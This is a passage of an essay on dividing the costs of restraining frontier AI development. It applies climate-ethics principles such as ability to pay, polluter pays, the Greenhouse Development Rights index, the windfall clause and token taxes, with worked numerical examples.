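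The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf would divide the whole cost of preventing climate change by ability to pay. According to McLaughlin, he follows Rawls in holding that we should judge a cooperative scheme that benefits everyone by its effects on the worst off, who do best if the rich pay most. Moellendorf also thinks that preventing climate change is more like designing new institutions than repairing something you broke. This is even more true of frontier AI, because there is no catastrophe to clean up and a treaty would have to create its inspectors and funds from nothing.

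### Measuring capacity

Charging everyone the same percentage can leave the poorest with too little to survive, even though it looks fair. Shue imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, the poorest of whom needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third, they raise $4,300 together, but the poorest has only $600 left.

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Right to development in a climate constrained world*, Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and Sivan Kartha solve this by counting only income above a development threshold, below which nobody has to contribute. If *y* is a person's income and *T* is the threshold, a country's capacity is

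*C* = the sum, over everyone in the country, of max(0, *y* − *T*).

The "max" means that a person below the threshold counts as zero, so they don't reduce the capacity of richer people. With a threshold of $750, Shue's three parties have capacities of $8,250, $2,250 and $150. To raise the same $4,300, each would pay about 40 percent of its capacity, and the poorest would keep about $840.

The threshold can give countries with the same total income very different capacities to pay. Suppose Country E has 20 million people who each earn $30,000 a year, and Country F has 100 million who each earn $6,000. Both have a total income of $600 billion, so a charge based on total income would be the same for each. With a threshold of $7,500, each person in E earns $22,500 above it, which gives E a capacity of $450 billion. F's capacity is zero because everyone there earns less than the threshold.

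F's capacity also depends on how income is distributed among its people. Suppose 10 million people in F earn $24,000 and the other 90 million earn $4,000. F's total income is still $600 billion, but its capacity is now $165 billion. If E and F split a bill, F would pay 27 percent.

| Capacity if the threshold is | Country E | Country F, equal incomes | Country F, unequal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
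| $5,000 | $500 billion | $100 billion | $190 billion |
| $7,500 | $450 billion | zero | $165 billion |
| $9,000 | $420 billion | zero | $150 billion |
| $14,600 | $308 billion | zero | $94 billion |

Baer and his co-authors count individuals' incomes because they don't think a country's average income should exempt its rich from paying. They give the example of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani, then the world's 14th richest man, who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. They argue that it would be absurd to ignore his billions or to count the small incomes of Indian peasants.

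But F's government would receive the bill, and it might raise the money by taxing food, which people below the threshold also buy. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, would accept some risk of this. He thinks an international agreement should set what each nation owes and let the nation decide, ideally by democratic debate, how to divide the cost among its citizens. A fund could respect that choice and still ask governments to show that nobody below the threshold was paying.

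The threshold is partly a matter of judgment. Baer and his co-authors chose $9,000 a year, 50% above a poverty line of $6,000. They set that poverty line at the income where malnutrition, high infant mortality and similar problems begin to disappear. A later version of their framework uses $7,500. In *Raising the Bar* (2025), Lant Pritchett and Martina Viarengo proposed a poverty line of $21.50 a day, or about $7,850 a year. Their estimates ranged from $19 to $40 a day, and the upper figure is the $14,600 a year in the table. The World Bank measures how far people fall short of $25 a day, or about $9,100 a year. All these figures are adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

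A threshold of $7,500 is therefore on the low side, but a higher one would not change much for E or F. The threshold matters most for countries where many people have incomes just above or below it. At $5,000, even the version of F with equal incomes would pay 17 percent of a bill split with E.

### Rich countries that built no frontier AI

McLaughlin argues that ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility in climate change. This works poorly for AI, because most rich countries have never built a frontier model and some may face restrictions themselves. Country A is a rich, restricted country that has never built one. It has 10 million people and produces $500 billion a year, so its capacity to pay is $425 billion if income is shared equally. Charging A to compensate restricted nations seems perverse when A is one of them.

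The problem mostly disappears if a country's own loss counts towards its share. The principle of fairness said that A should bear a fair part of everyone's losses, including its own, but it didn't say how large that part should be. Capacity can set it. Let *L* be the total loss of all restricted nations, *Lᵢ* the loss of country *i*, *Cᵢ* its capacity and *C* now the capacity of the whole world. Country *i* should then receive

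*Lᵢ* − (*Cᵢ* / *C*) × *L*,

and it should pay if the result is negative. Suppose the world's capacity is $85 trillion, so that A has half a percent of it, and restricted nations lose $20 billion a year in total. A's part is $100 million. Since it loses $1.25 billion, it should receive $1.15 billion. Country B, where the average income is $2,000, has no capacity if its people earn about the same, and it should receive its whole loss of $39 million. Country H, which is as rich as A but never had any prospect of building frontier AI, should pay $100 million, or $10 a person.

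H may still ask why it should pay at all. Shue's principle applies to parties who are "bound to contribute to some common endeavour", so the answer depends on whether every country must help prevent an AI catastrophe. If so, H owes a share, just as it would if an asteroid were approaching. If the only duty is for the builders to make their own work safe, H can refuse, unless Caney is right that being able to help is enough to create a duty to do so.

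The formula gives a strange result under a complete halt. Suppose the United States and China each give up $40 billion a year and everyone else gives up $20 billion in total. If the United States has 30 percent of the world's capacity, its share of the $100 billion total is $30 billion, so other countries would owe it $10 billion. H would have to pay $500 million a year, mostly because of what the two leaders gave up. One could exclude the leaders' losses because their race made the halt necessary, but that is a polluter-pays argument, and ability to pay alone gives no reason to exclude them.

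### Who should receive the money

If states should pay because they are rich, it may seem that the money should go to countries according to their need. A rich state could then give its money to the poorest countries, most of which never had a chance of building frontier AI, and give nothing to the restricted nations.

But how much each party should pay is a separate question from who should receive the money. When a government takes someone's house to build a railway, it pays the owner from general taxation. Each taxpayer's contribution depends on income, and the owner's claim on the value of the house. Poorer people elsewhere in the country may need the money more, but the government can't give it to them and leave the owner with nothing.

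Ability to pay can set how much each country contributes while another principle sets who receives the money. For restricted nations, that principle could be fairness, since they bear costs for a good that everyone shares, or polluter pays, since the builders of frontier AI used up the safety margin. A restricted nation without such a claim can appeal only to need, which would make any payment aid rather than compensation.

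Shue argues that poor countries shouldn't bear the costs of their own cooperation. A poor nation that holds back at others' request therefore has a claim to payment that an equally poor nation lacks if nobody has asked it to hold back. The claim covers only the cost of holding back, which is 80 cents a person for Country B. The much larger $1.2 billion, for AI subscriptions that its people can't afford, would still be aid.

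### Slowing the leaders

Unlike polluter pays, ability to pay does not charge developers more for adding to the danger, so it gives them no incentive to avoid doing so. In the earlier illustration, with two American frontier companies and one Chinese, the United States would pay 67 percent of a $20 billion bill under polluter pays, or $13.3 billion. If a third American company started building equally risky systems, the American share would rise to 75 percent, or $15 billion. Under ability to pay, the United States would owe $6 billion in either case. Even if the new company led governments to tighten the restrictions, so that other nations lost a further $2 billion, the United States would pay only $600 million of that.

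Governments have other ways to slow AI development. Under a treaty that caps computation, inspectors would slow it by enforcing the cap, so the payments would only have to be fair. A charge might not slow developers much either. The extra $1.7 billion a year for the whole American industry would be less than a fifth of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for one quarter of 2026. The objection is more serious under export controls, which usually don't limit what companies in the United States may build.

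People also worry that charging the rich will discourage them from producing more. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce, but not an unlimited one. A $20 billion bill would take about 0.02 percent of the world's income above the threshold, which is too little to discourage anyone from working.

Leaders could also use the principle to justify delaying payment. McLaughlin describes an argument that future generations should pay for climate policy because they will probably be richer. This argument is even stronger for AI if AI makes the world much richer. Caney answers that preventing climate change later would cost far more, and that it is wrong to let people be harmed and plan to compensate them afterwards. Restricted nations would similarly object to waiting until 2060 for money they lost in 2027. Rich states could avoid this delay by borrowing now and leaving later taxpayers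 to repay the loan. But that would charge people who took no part in the race, and they may not be so rich if a long halt has slowed growth.

### Paying with access instead of money

Money is only one measure of capacity. Moellendorf uses the human development index, which combines income with health and education, and McLaughlin notes that Miller also considers how easily a country could cut its emissions. The equivalent for AI would be how easily a country or company could supply what restricted nations lack. By that measure, a few frontier developers and the states that host them have far more capacity than their incomes suggest.

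Suppose a $20 monthly subscription costs the developer $4 to provide, because it has already paid to train the model. H would pay $1.2 billion a year at the normal price for subscriptions for 5 million people in Country B, while the developer could provide them for $240 million. If one of the diners in Caney's example is a doctor, she should treat the sick person, and the others can pay for the medicine. Similarly, developers could supply access at cost, and rich countries without developers could reimburse them.

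The saving depends on the developer having spare computing power. When chips are scarce, serving people in B may mean turning away paying customers, which brings the developer's real cost close to the full price.

A fund would also have to decide how much credit to give for access. If it counted subscriptions at their normal price, a developer could settle a debt of $1.2 billion by spending $240 million. Climate finance has a similar problem with loans, which governments report at face value even though the borrower has to repay them. *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025), a report by the Civil Society Equity Review, a coalition of campaign groups, cites an Oxfam estimate that rich countries' climate assistance in 2022 was really worth $28 billion to $35 billion, about a third of what they had promised. Counting access at what it costs the developer to supply would avoid most of this overstatement,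 but inspectors would need to see the developer's accounts.

Restricted nations may also prefer money to AI access, because a supplier can cut off access. A fund could reduce that risk by buying from several developers in different countries under long contracts, though nearly all the possible suppliers are in the United States and China.

### When some countries refuse to pay

Suppose the United States refuses to pay its $6 billion of the $20 billion bill. The other countries could pay only their original shares, leaving restricted nations with $14 billion. Or they could divide the missing $6 billion among themselves, raising each of their bills by 43 percent. Miller asks whether countries that comply with a climate agreement should do what it requires, do more to make up for the countries that don't comply, or do less because those countries aren't doing their fair share.

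It is hard to justify H paying less, since the restricted nations would then lose even more because of the United States' refusal. One argument for H paying more is that their losses are as large as they were before the refusal. The objections are that H has already paid its share and that covering for the United States would reward refusal. If another country with 15 percent of the world's capacity also refused, H's bill would rise from $143 million to $182 million, giving H more reason to refuse as well.

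One way to choose is by how urgent each claim is. Suppose $2 billion of the bill would protect poor countries from falling further below a decent minimum, while $18 billion would replace the lost prospects of rich countries. The fund could pay the poor countries in full from the $14 billion it has, then use the remaining $12 billion to pay the rich ones two thirds of what they lost. H would pay nothing extra. Other countries should increase their payments only if the fund couldn't cover even the urgent claims. Shue similarly suggests that arrangements at one level, such as the international one, could back up arrangements that fail at another.

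A country that covers another's share should have a claim on the country that defaulted, and the fund could record the amount as a debt. McLaughlin thinks default is also a wrong in itself. He argues that when developed states fail to do their part in preventing climate change, they disrespect particular people or groups today who have morally important connections to those most vulnerable to it. On that view, paying later wouldn't fully put things right.

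Miller doubts that states need a world government to make them pay. He suggests that states could refuse trade agreements to those that default, but he relies mainly on fairness, because he expects most governments to keep an agreement if they consider its costs fair and others keep it too. Ability to pay may have an advantage in securing compliance, since it would charge the United States $6 billion instead of $13.3 billion. But it would also charge many more countries, any of which might default, and Norway's negotiators would have a strong reason to argue for polluter pays.

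Experience with climate funds is discouraging. According to the Civil Society Equity Review, governments pledged $788 million to a new fund for loss and damage in 2023, but almost two years later they had delivered only $367 million, and none of it had reached the affected communities.

A treaty could let a restricted nation suspend its obligations if the payments stop. That would give the payers a strong reason to keep paying, but each suspension might add another frontier developer. A safer treaty would release the nation only from lesser obligations, such as limits on the chips it may own for running existing models, and keep the ban on training new ones.

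## Combining the three principles into one set of shares

Norway would do best under polluter pays and the United States under ability to pay, so each could call that principle the fair one. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* (Mittiga, 2019) describes governments doing much the same over climate change. The US Senate gave unfairness as one reason for refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and President Trump used it to defend leaving the Paris Accord. India, the world's third largest emitter, has argued that expecting more of it while it is still developing would be unfair.

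Mittiga thinks a satisfactory answer must cover all the costs and reflect both how much each state contributed to the problem and how much it can afford. None of the three principles does all of this in its standard form. Polluter pays leaves gaps where the polluters are dead or poor, beneficiary pays can charge poor people for small gains, and ability to pay assigns costs without regard to who created the danger. Most climate ethicists therefore combine principles. Some apply them in order, using each principle only for the costs left over from the one before. Others give each principle a weight and add up the results. All of them write about climate change, so applying their methods to frontier AI is an inference.

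### Polluters first, then the wealthy

Caney argues that people should first bear the costs of the climate change they caused, as long as paying doesn't push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy should then cover the remainder, and those whose wealth came about unjustly should cover more of it.

Caney rejects beneficiary pays as a separate principle, but he uses people's gains to decide what innocent polluters owe. Suppose you harm someone on the other side of the globe by treading on a certain spot, and you couldn't have known. Caney thinks it would be unfair to make you pay the cost. But if treading there also benefits you, you have much less reason to complain, and he would charge you up to the value of the benefit. If an AI company caused $5 billion of losses before anyone could have known the danger, and gained $2 billion from the work, it would owe $2 billion. The other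 $3 billion would be added to the remainder.

Most builders of frontier AI can still be charged, so the remainder would be much smaller than in climate change. Caney's order would therefore put most of the cost on the builders and leave little for countries like Norway.

### Polluters with good reasons

Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, agrees with Caney that a theory should draw on several values, but thinks Caney's version treats badly off people wrongly. Caney would charge every polluter above the poverty line the same rate. Someone who burns fuel to keep warm in a very cold country would pay as much per kilo of carbon as someone who likes powerful cars.

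For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to living in a cold country is being unable to use other people's models. A developer in a country that American companies refuse to serve has a better reason to train its own model than one that wants a bigger share of a market it already supplies. On Knight's view, the first developer should probably pay less for adding the same risk.

Knight also objects to the exemption for the poor. A person just below the poverty line pays nothing for their pollution, while a person just above it pays in full. Someone below the line could heat their home with coal because it is slightly cheaper than clean energy, even if it is far dirtier. Caney replied in correspondence that he would allow poor people only the emissions they need to be able to reach a decent standard of living, and would hold them responsible for how they used those emissions. Knight answers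 that some might need the small saving from coal to be able to reach that standard, and they could still burn the coal without penalty.

Poor countries can't afford to train frontier models, so this objection matters less for AI. But the exemption could be abused in another way. An American company might build its data center in a poor country and claim that country's exemption. To prevent this, a treaty would have to consider the owner's wealth as well as the host country's.

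Knight's other example compares a saint with a tyrant. The saint pollutes moderately and devotes her life to justice. The tyrant pollutes slightly less, because he has spent stolen Nazi gold on wind turbines, so he owes less for the climate than she does. Caney replied that his principle would allow the tyrant to pay the saint's climate debt, but Knight objects that it doesn't require him to. Knight also finds Caney inconsistent, because Caney asks whether people's wealth came from any kind of injustice when he divides the remainder, but asks only about their pollution when he charges polluters.

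Knight would judge a division of costs by how much it raises people's overall level of advantage, how much it helps the worst off, and how closely it matches what people have to how responsibly they have chosen. He would relieve people in cold countries of part of their heating costs but leave them some reason to pollute less. He would tax poor people's coal fires if the poor as a whole gained more from a safer climate than they lost in tax.

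Applied to frontier AI, Knight's account would protect poor countries and charge reckless developers more than careful ones. It would also seem to favour a nation that chose to give up frontier AI over one that export controls stopped, because only the first made a praiseworthy choice. That conflicts with Armstrong's example of the sleeper, who saved the others' food unwillingly and still deserved their contributions. Knight's account is also hard to use in negotiations because he doesn't give the three values weights, so nobody could calculate a country's bill from them.

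### Can governments settle this bill separately?

Knight's saint and tyrant raise the question of whether anyone can divide the cost of one problem fairly while ignoring every other injustice. Caney's later chapter, *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, distinguishes three approaches to this question. Isolationism applies a principle to climate costs alone. Moderate integrationism also has a special principle for climate costs, but other considerations can qualify it. Similarly, a court might punish drivers according to how far they exceeded the speed limit, but be lenient with one who was escaping an attacker. Strong integrationism has no special principle for climate costs. On this view, they belong in one package with everything else that people gain and bear, including health care, trade and development, and the package should be just as a whole.

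Caney defends the strong version because he thinks the reasons for each principle apply well beyond climate change. If the rich should pay more because this makes the world more equal, they should pay more towards other costs too. Polluter pays rests on the idea that people should answer for their choices. But Caney points out that Rawls and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who both defended that idea, applied it only where people already have a fair share of resources and opportunities.

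On this view, there is no single correct way to divide climate costs. A rich country that already pays for a lot of development abroad might owe less than an equally rich country that pays for little. Each country would then have a reason to exaggerate how much it spends on development abroad, and the fund would have to check its claims.

Isolationists often defend their approach as practical, since governments that will never agree about global justice might still agree on how to share a single cost. Caney replies that this shows only that negotiators should sometimes act as if isolationism were true. He also doubts that narrow talks are always easier. For example, governments reached agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer when they also negotiated over finance and substitute technologies.

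Strong integrationism would threaten the claims of rich restricted nations. Country A, the rich country in the earlier examples, loses only $125 a person a year out of an average income of $50,000. If its people still have more than a fair share of the world's wealth after that loss, a theory that considers only their overall share gives no reason to pay them. Poor countries would still have a claim, but it would rest on their poverty rather than their loss, so compensation would become aid.

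The earlier comparison with a house taken for a railway doesn't answer this, because a government also taxes the homeowner according to income, and no world government taxes countries that way. A defender of compensation could still argue that even if the world's wealth is unfairly divided, it may be a further unfairness for A to bear the cost of something that benefits everyone.

A treaty on frontier AI would probably have to take the moderate position, with a separate bill and an exemption for the poor. The best-known formula in the climate literature does roughly this.

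### An index of responsibility and capacity

The formula comes from Greenhouse Development Rights, the framework for which Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha devised the development threshold. Its second edition, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, gives each country a share of the world's climate costs:

*RCI* = *aR* + *bC*, where *a* + *b* = 1.

*RCI* stands for the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator. *C* is the country's share of the world's capacity, counted above the development threshold. *R* is its share of the world's responsibility, measured by the carbon dioxide it has emitted from fossil fuels since 1990. Emissions from spending below the threshold don't count, because Baer and his co-authors think people are responsible for luxury emissions but not for those they need to survive. They weight *R* and *C* at 0.5 each but accept that other weights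 could be defended.

For 2010 they projected that the United States would have 36.4 percent of the world's responsibility and 29.7 percent of its capacity, which gives it 33 percent of the bill. They also calculated that if the climate programme cost 1 percent of the world's output, an American earning $30,000 would pay $395 in 2020. A Swede with the same income would pay $177, because Sweden has emitted little for a country of its wealth. A person earning $5,000 would pay nothing in either country.

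The first edition used a single set of data and gave China a fixed share of 7 percent. According to the project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights (2009), the new version uses projections, so China's share rises from 5.5 percent in 2010 to 10.4 percent in 2020 and 15.3 percent in 2030. An index for AI would need revising even more often, since a country without a frontier developer might gain one within a few years.

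The weights make little difference to how rich and poor countries divide the cost of climate change. In the 2010 projection, high-income countries had 77.9 percent of the responsibility and 76.9 percent of the capacity, so no choice of weights could change their combined share by more than one percentage point. The same team later built *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, an online SEI tool that lets users set the weights and the start date. In a similar tool for frontier AI, the weights would matter far more to a country like Norway.

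### A worked example

Suppose four countries have to divide a bill of $60 billion a year. All figures here are invented. Country J hosts most of the frontier firms. Country K hosts some and has a lower income. Country M is rich and uses AI without developing it, but has contributed slightly to the danger, perhaps by selling chip-making tools. Country N is poor.

| Share of | J (hosts most firms) | K (hosts some, lower income) | M (rich, only uses AI) | N (poor) |
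|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the danger | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Benefit from AI | 50% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Capacity to pay | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0% |

The next table gives what each country would pay, in billions of dollars a year.

| Rule | J | K | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 42 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Beneficiary pays | 30 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Ability to pay | 27 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
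| Equal weights for all three | 33 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 40% of the bill by contribution, the rest by capacity | 33 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 0 |

The equal-weights row is the average of the three rows above it. The last row follows Caney's order, without his extra charge for unjust wealth. It assumes that builders who can still pay caused 40 percent of the loss, or $24 billion. J pays 70 percent of that, or $16.8 billion. The other $36 billion is divided by ability to pay, and J pays 45 percent of it, or $16.2 billion. J's total is $33 billion under both combined rules, which is a coincidence.

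J pays the most under every rule, but its negotiators can lower its bill from $42 billion to $27 billion by arguing for a different principle. M has much more at stake for its size, because its bill varies eightfold, from $3 billion to $24 billion. The choice of principle therefore matters most to rich countries that use AI but don't build it. J and K would both prefer ability to pay, and M would prefer polluter pays.

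N pays $1 billion under equal weights because it gains a little from AI. In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney gives the example of an Indian peasant who has no electricity but benefits from someone else's excessive use of it. He thinks it would be wrong to charge her because she still has less than she is entitled to. An exemption like the one in Greenhouse Development Rights would cancel N's bill, and the other three would divide the $1 billion.

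With N exempt, beneficiary pays changes the bills very little. If the countries dropped it and weighted contribution and capacity at one half each, J would pay $34.5 billion, K $12 billion and M $13.5 billion. These bills are close to those under equal weights because each country's share of the benefit lies between its other two shares. Caney asks how to decide the weight of beneficiary pays, and why a gain should create a duty when the polluter is dead but not when the polluter is alive. With these figures, negotiators could leave both questions open, and it would cost no country more than $1.5 billion a year.

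### Weights that people choose and shares they have to find out

Charging 40 percent of the bill by contribution and 60 percent by capacity gives the same result as an index with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but the numbers come from different places. Governments choose the weights in an index and can keep them whatever happens. In Caney's order, the 40 percent is an estimate of how much of the loss was caused by builders who can still pay, so it has to change when the facts change.

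Suppose new evidence raises the estimate from 40 percent to 80 percent, and nothing else changes.

| Part of the bill divided by contribution | J | K | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 39 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 0 |

J's bill rises by $6 billion and K's by $2.4 billion, while M's falls by more than half. Every ten percentage points cuts M's bill by $2.1 billion and adds $1.5 billion to J's and $0.6 billion to K's. If the governments had adopted fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, M would still pay $15.6 billion even after everyone accepted that the builders had caused most of the loss.

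Caney's order is fairer to M because it never charges M for a loss that a solvent builder caused. But it gives J a reason to argue that much of the loss is nobody's fault, and M a reason to argue the opposite. Someone both trust would have to settle the dispute, probably every few years. Fixed weights avoid this, so governments might accept them as a compromise.

M's small bill under polluter pays also depends on counting contributions where the firms are based. Mittiga wants to charge countries for the emissions from making the goods they consume, wherever the factories are, and finds that the resulting shares closely follow what countries can afford. An equivalent rule for AI would count a model's risk where people use it. If M's share of the contribution rose to 25 percent, matching its share of the benefit, it would owe $15 billion under polluter pays instead of $3 billion. Its largest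 bill under the three principles would then be at most 1.6 times its smallest.

The comparison with consumer goods is only partly convincing. M's customers help pay for the next training run, much as people who buy steel pay for the coal used to make it. But much of the danger comes from decisions that customers don't make and may not know about, such as how quickly to train a new model and how carefully to test it.

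## Whether to charge states, firms or users of AI

In the last example, Country J owed $16.8 billion for its part in the danger, but the calculation did not determine who in J should pay. J's government subsidises and regulates the AI industry, its companies decide what to train, and their shareholders and users gain from the results. A fund could charge any of them.

### States that host the developers

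Only a government can sign a treaty, collect taxes and punish people who don't pay. The US government has also helped finance the AI race. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Not all of that was for AI, but Ramzanali thinks AI has almost certainly cost the public far more than it has contributed, counting decades of government research spending. A government that subsidises a dangerous activity adds to the danger, so the polluter pays principle gives a reason to charge it.

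Charging a state means charging its citizens, most of whom had no say in the race. Under polluter pays, the American share of a $20 billion bill was $13.3 billion, or about $40 per American. Ramzanali reports that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on work, so workers, including some whose jobs AI may replace, would pay roughly $10 billion of that share. Citizens often pay for government decisions they disliked, for instance when a city settles a lawsuit over police violence. That practice supports charging a government for its own subsidies and permissions, but not for everything a private company did.

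A host state could instead collect the money from its companies and owe the fund any shortfall. Similarly, under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, the operator's insurance pays before the state does.

### The case for charging companies

Governments have led the climate negotiations and have mostly asked each other for money. Grasso (2024), in *The Case for Climate Reparations by Fossil Fuel Companies*, argues that oil, gas and coal companies themselves owe reparations. His reasons are that the companies knew their products caused dangerous climate change, carried on regardless, and could have moved into less polluting business, and that some ran successful campaigns of denial to obstruct climate policy.

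AI developers clearly knew about the danger and carried on. It is less clear whether they had an alternative. A developer could have trained models more slowly or built only narrow ones for medicine, but it would have fallen behind its rivals. An oil company that left its oil in the ground would have fallen behind too, and Grasso doesn't accept that as an excuse. The charge of denial fits AI developers badly, since the heads of several leading ones have publicly warned of the risk.

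The case against AI companies is in one respect stronger than the case against oil companies. A frontier developer runs the dangerous training itself and decides how carefully to test the result, while most of the emissions that Grasso counts against oil companies come from their customers' cars, boilers and power stations. In an earlier paper, *Time to pay the piper*, Grasso and Heede (2023) gave producers, consumers and political authorities a third of the responsibility each, and admitted that they had no objective basis for the split. For frontier AI, the producers' share should probably be well over a third.

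Grasso also thinks oil companies can afford to pay. Saudi Aramco would owe $56 billion a year, just over a quarter of its 2022 profits. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Under polluter pays, companies owe for the harm they cause even if they lose money. But a charge on profits would collect nothing from these three leading developers, and they would have to use their investors' money to pay a charge on revenue or computing.

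Companies that are short of cash could pay in shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on these three companies that would give Americans part of their shares, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Shares would be an awkward way to compensate restricted nations, because the shares would be worth more if the developers raced ahead.

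Companies could also threaten to leave. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. Frontier developers are less free to move than most software companies, because they need huge numbers of chips and a handful of countries control the supply. If those countries agreed to sell only to developers that paid, a developer would gain nothing by moving.

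Equally dangerous companies could also be charged different amounts depending on where they are based. Grasso and Heede would charge fossil fuel companies in rich countries in full, state-owned companies in middle-income countries half, and those in poorer countries nothing. A year later, Grasso redid the calculation, adjusting each bill by how far the company's home country had exceeded its fair share of emissions. PetroChina's bill fell from $7.2 billion a year to nothing, and the bill for Russia's Gazprom rose from $20.1 billion to $52.2 billion.

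Grasso and Heede have a good reason to charge some oil companies less, since poorer countries depend on them for tax revenue, jobs and social programmes. No country depends on a frontier AI developer in that way, so there is little reason to charge one less because of where it is based. Grasso would also collect from investor-owned companies in rich countries before state-owned ones elsewhere. For AI, that could mean charging American developers but not any state-owned Chinese rivals, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

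Grasso doesn't expect companies to pay voluntarily, because reparations bring them no side benefits. Governments would have to make them pay. As a first step, he suggests a non-binding declaration like the one governments endorsed in Washington in 1998 on returning art the Nazis had confiscated.

### Users and shareholders

The beneficiary-pays principle would extend the bill to the people who gain from AI, but most users gain too little to be worth charging directly. If two billion users split an annual bill of $60 billion equally, each would owe $30. In the earlier example, the average user in Country B, a poor country, gained only $40 a year. Heavy users in rich companies gain far more, though their gains have no fixed relation to how much they use AI.

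Shareholders' gains are larger and easier to measure, because shares have a price. But the people who own shares when the fund charges a company may not be the people who gained. If someone bought shares in an AI company in 2020 and sold them at a profit in 2026, the charge would fall on the new owner, who may have made nothing. A capital gains tax would reach the seller, who may live in Norway or Singapore rather than in the company's home state.

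### A promise to share enormous profits

The best-known plan for collecting from AI companies is a voluntary contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The rate rises with the company's annual profit as a share of world output, in bands like those of an income tax.

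| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20 percent of the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit.

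The clause mainly follows beneficiary pays, though its rising rates also partly reflect ability to pay. But it would pay far too late to help restricted nations that are losing money now. If world output is $110 trillion, a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes $110 billion, and it would need a profit of about $1.35 trillion to owe $60 billion.

That distance is also why O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign. They calculated that a company with a 1 percent chance of earning such a windfall by 2060 would take on an expected cost of only about $650 million in present value. In return it would get a better reputation with employees, customers and governments. They also warned that companies would be less willing to sign as the windfall came closer.

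One criticism is that companies could evade the clause. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It might also pay its shareholders before the clause takes effect. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American law only lets companies pay dividends out of what is left after their debts, but *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, still lists early dividends as a risk and recommends explicit promises to act in good faith. Investors might also prefer rivals that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could give away shares instead of cash and then sell new investors shares with a prior claim on profits, but they concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

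Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make a more basic objection in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. The clause takes effect only after one company has become richer than any in history, and such a company could probably ignore a contract. Governments would be likely to break it up or nationalise it first. The US government broke up the telephone monopoly Bell, whose revenue never exceeded 0.4 percent of world output. Under the clause's rates, a company earning a tenth of world output would give away about 1.81 percent of world output, or 18 percent of its profits. Huang and Manning mistakenly give the figure as 1.81 percent of profits, but this doesn't affect their objection about timing.

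No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns as a precedent. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware later allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation in exchange for 20 concessions. Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold any windfall for all of humanity and pay the poorest people first. Those payments would be aid, and a rich restricted nation like Country A might wait a long time to be paid.

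### Surcharges on use

A token tax would raise money much sooner. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers already bill many customers by the token. Under Irwin and colleagues' version, the provider would owe the tax to the customer's country, wherever the data center is. For example, at a 10 percent rate, a provider that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents.

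A provider could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the chips use its own records to check the provider's figures. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard rate based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system from inside. Irwin and colleagues concede that only the inspection would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the other two methods. Companies that run free, downloadable models on their own machines could avoid the tax.

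Tokens are also an inconsistent tax base. Different models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and translating it can change the number again. One expert in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* warns that a tax will run into difficulty if officials can't define a token. Taxing the value of sales would avoid some of these problems.

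Politicians have begun to take up the idea. Osmonbekov describes a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in August 2026 that would charge big AI companies either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue, whichever brings in more, with rates that rise with unemployment. The bill would spend the money on jobs in the US. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 percent. *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026) reports on a similar idea for repairing Britain's public finances. At 3 percent of revenue, AI companies would need to sell $2 trillion of services a year to cover a cost of $60 billion.

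A token tax roughly follows beneficiary pays because people who use more AI usually gain more from it. It follows the principle less closely if business use is exempt. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, and Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood also distinguish final services from productive investment in Brookings' *Future tax policy*. They aim to avoid discouraging investment. But a student who pays for a chatbot would then contribute to the fund directly, while a bank that used the same model to save millions would not.

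### Permits for computing power

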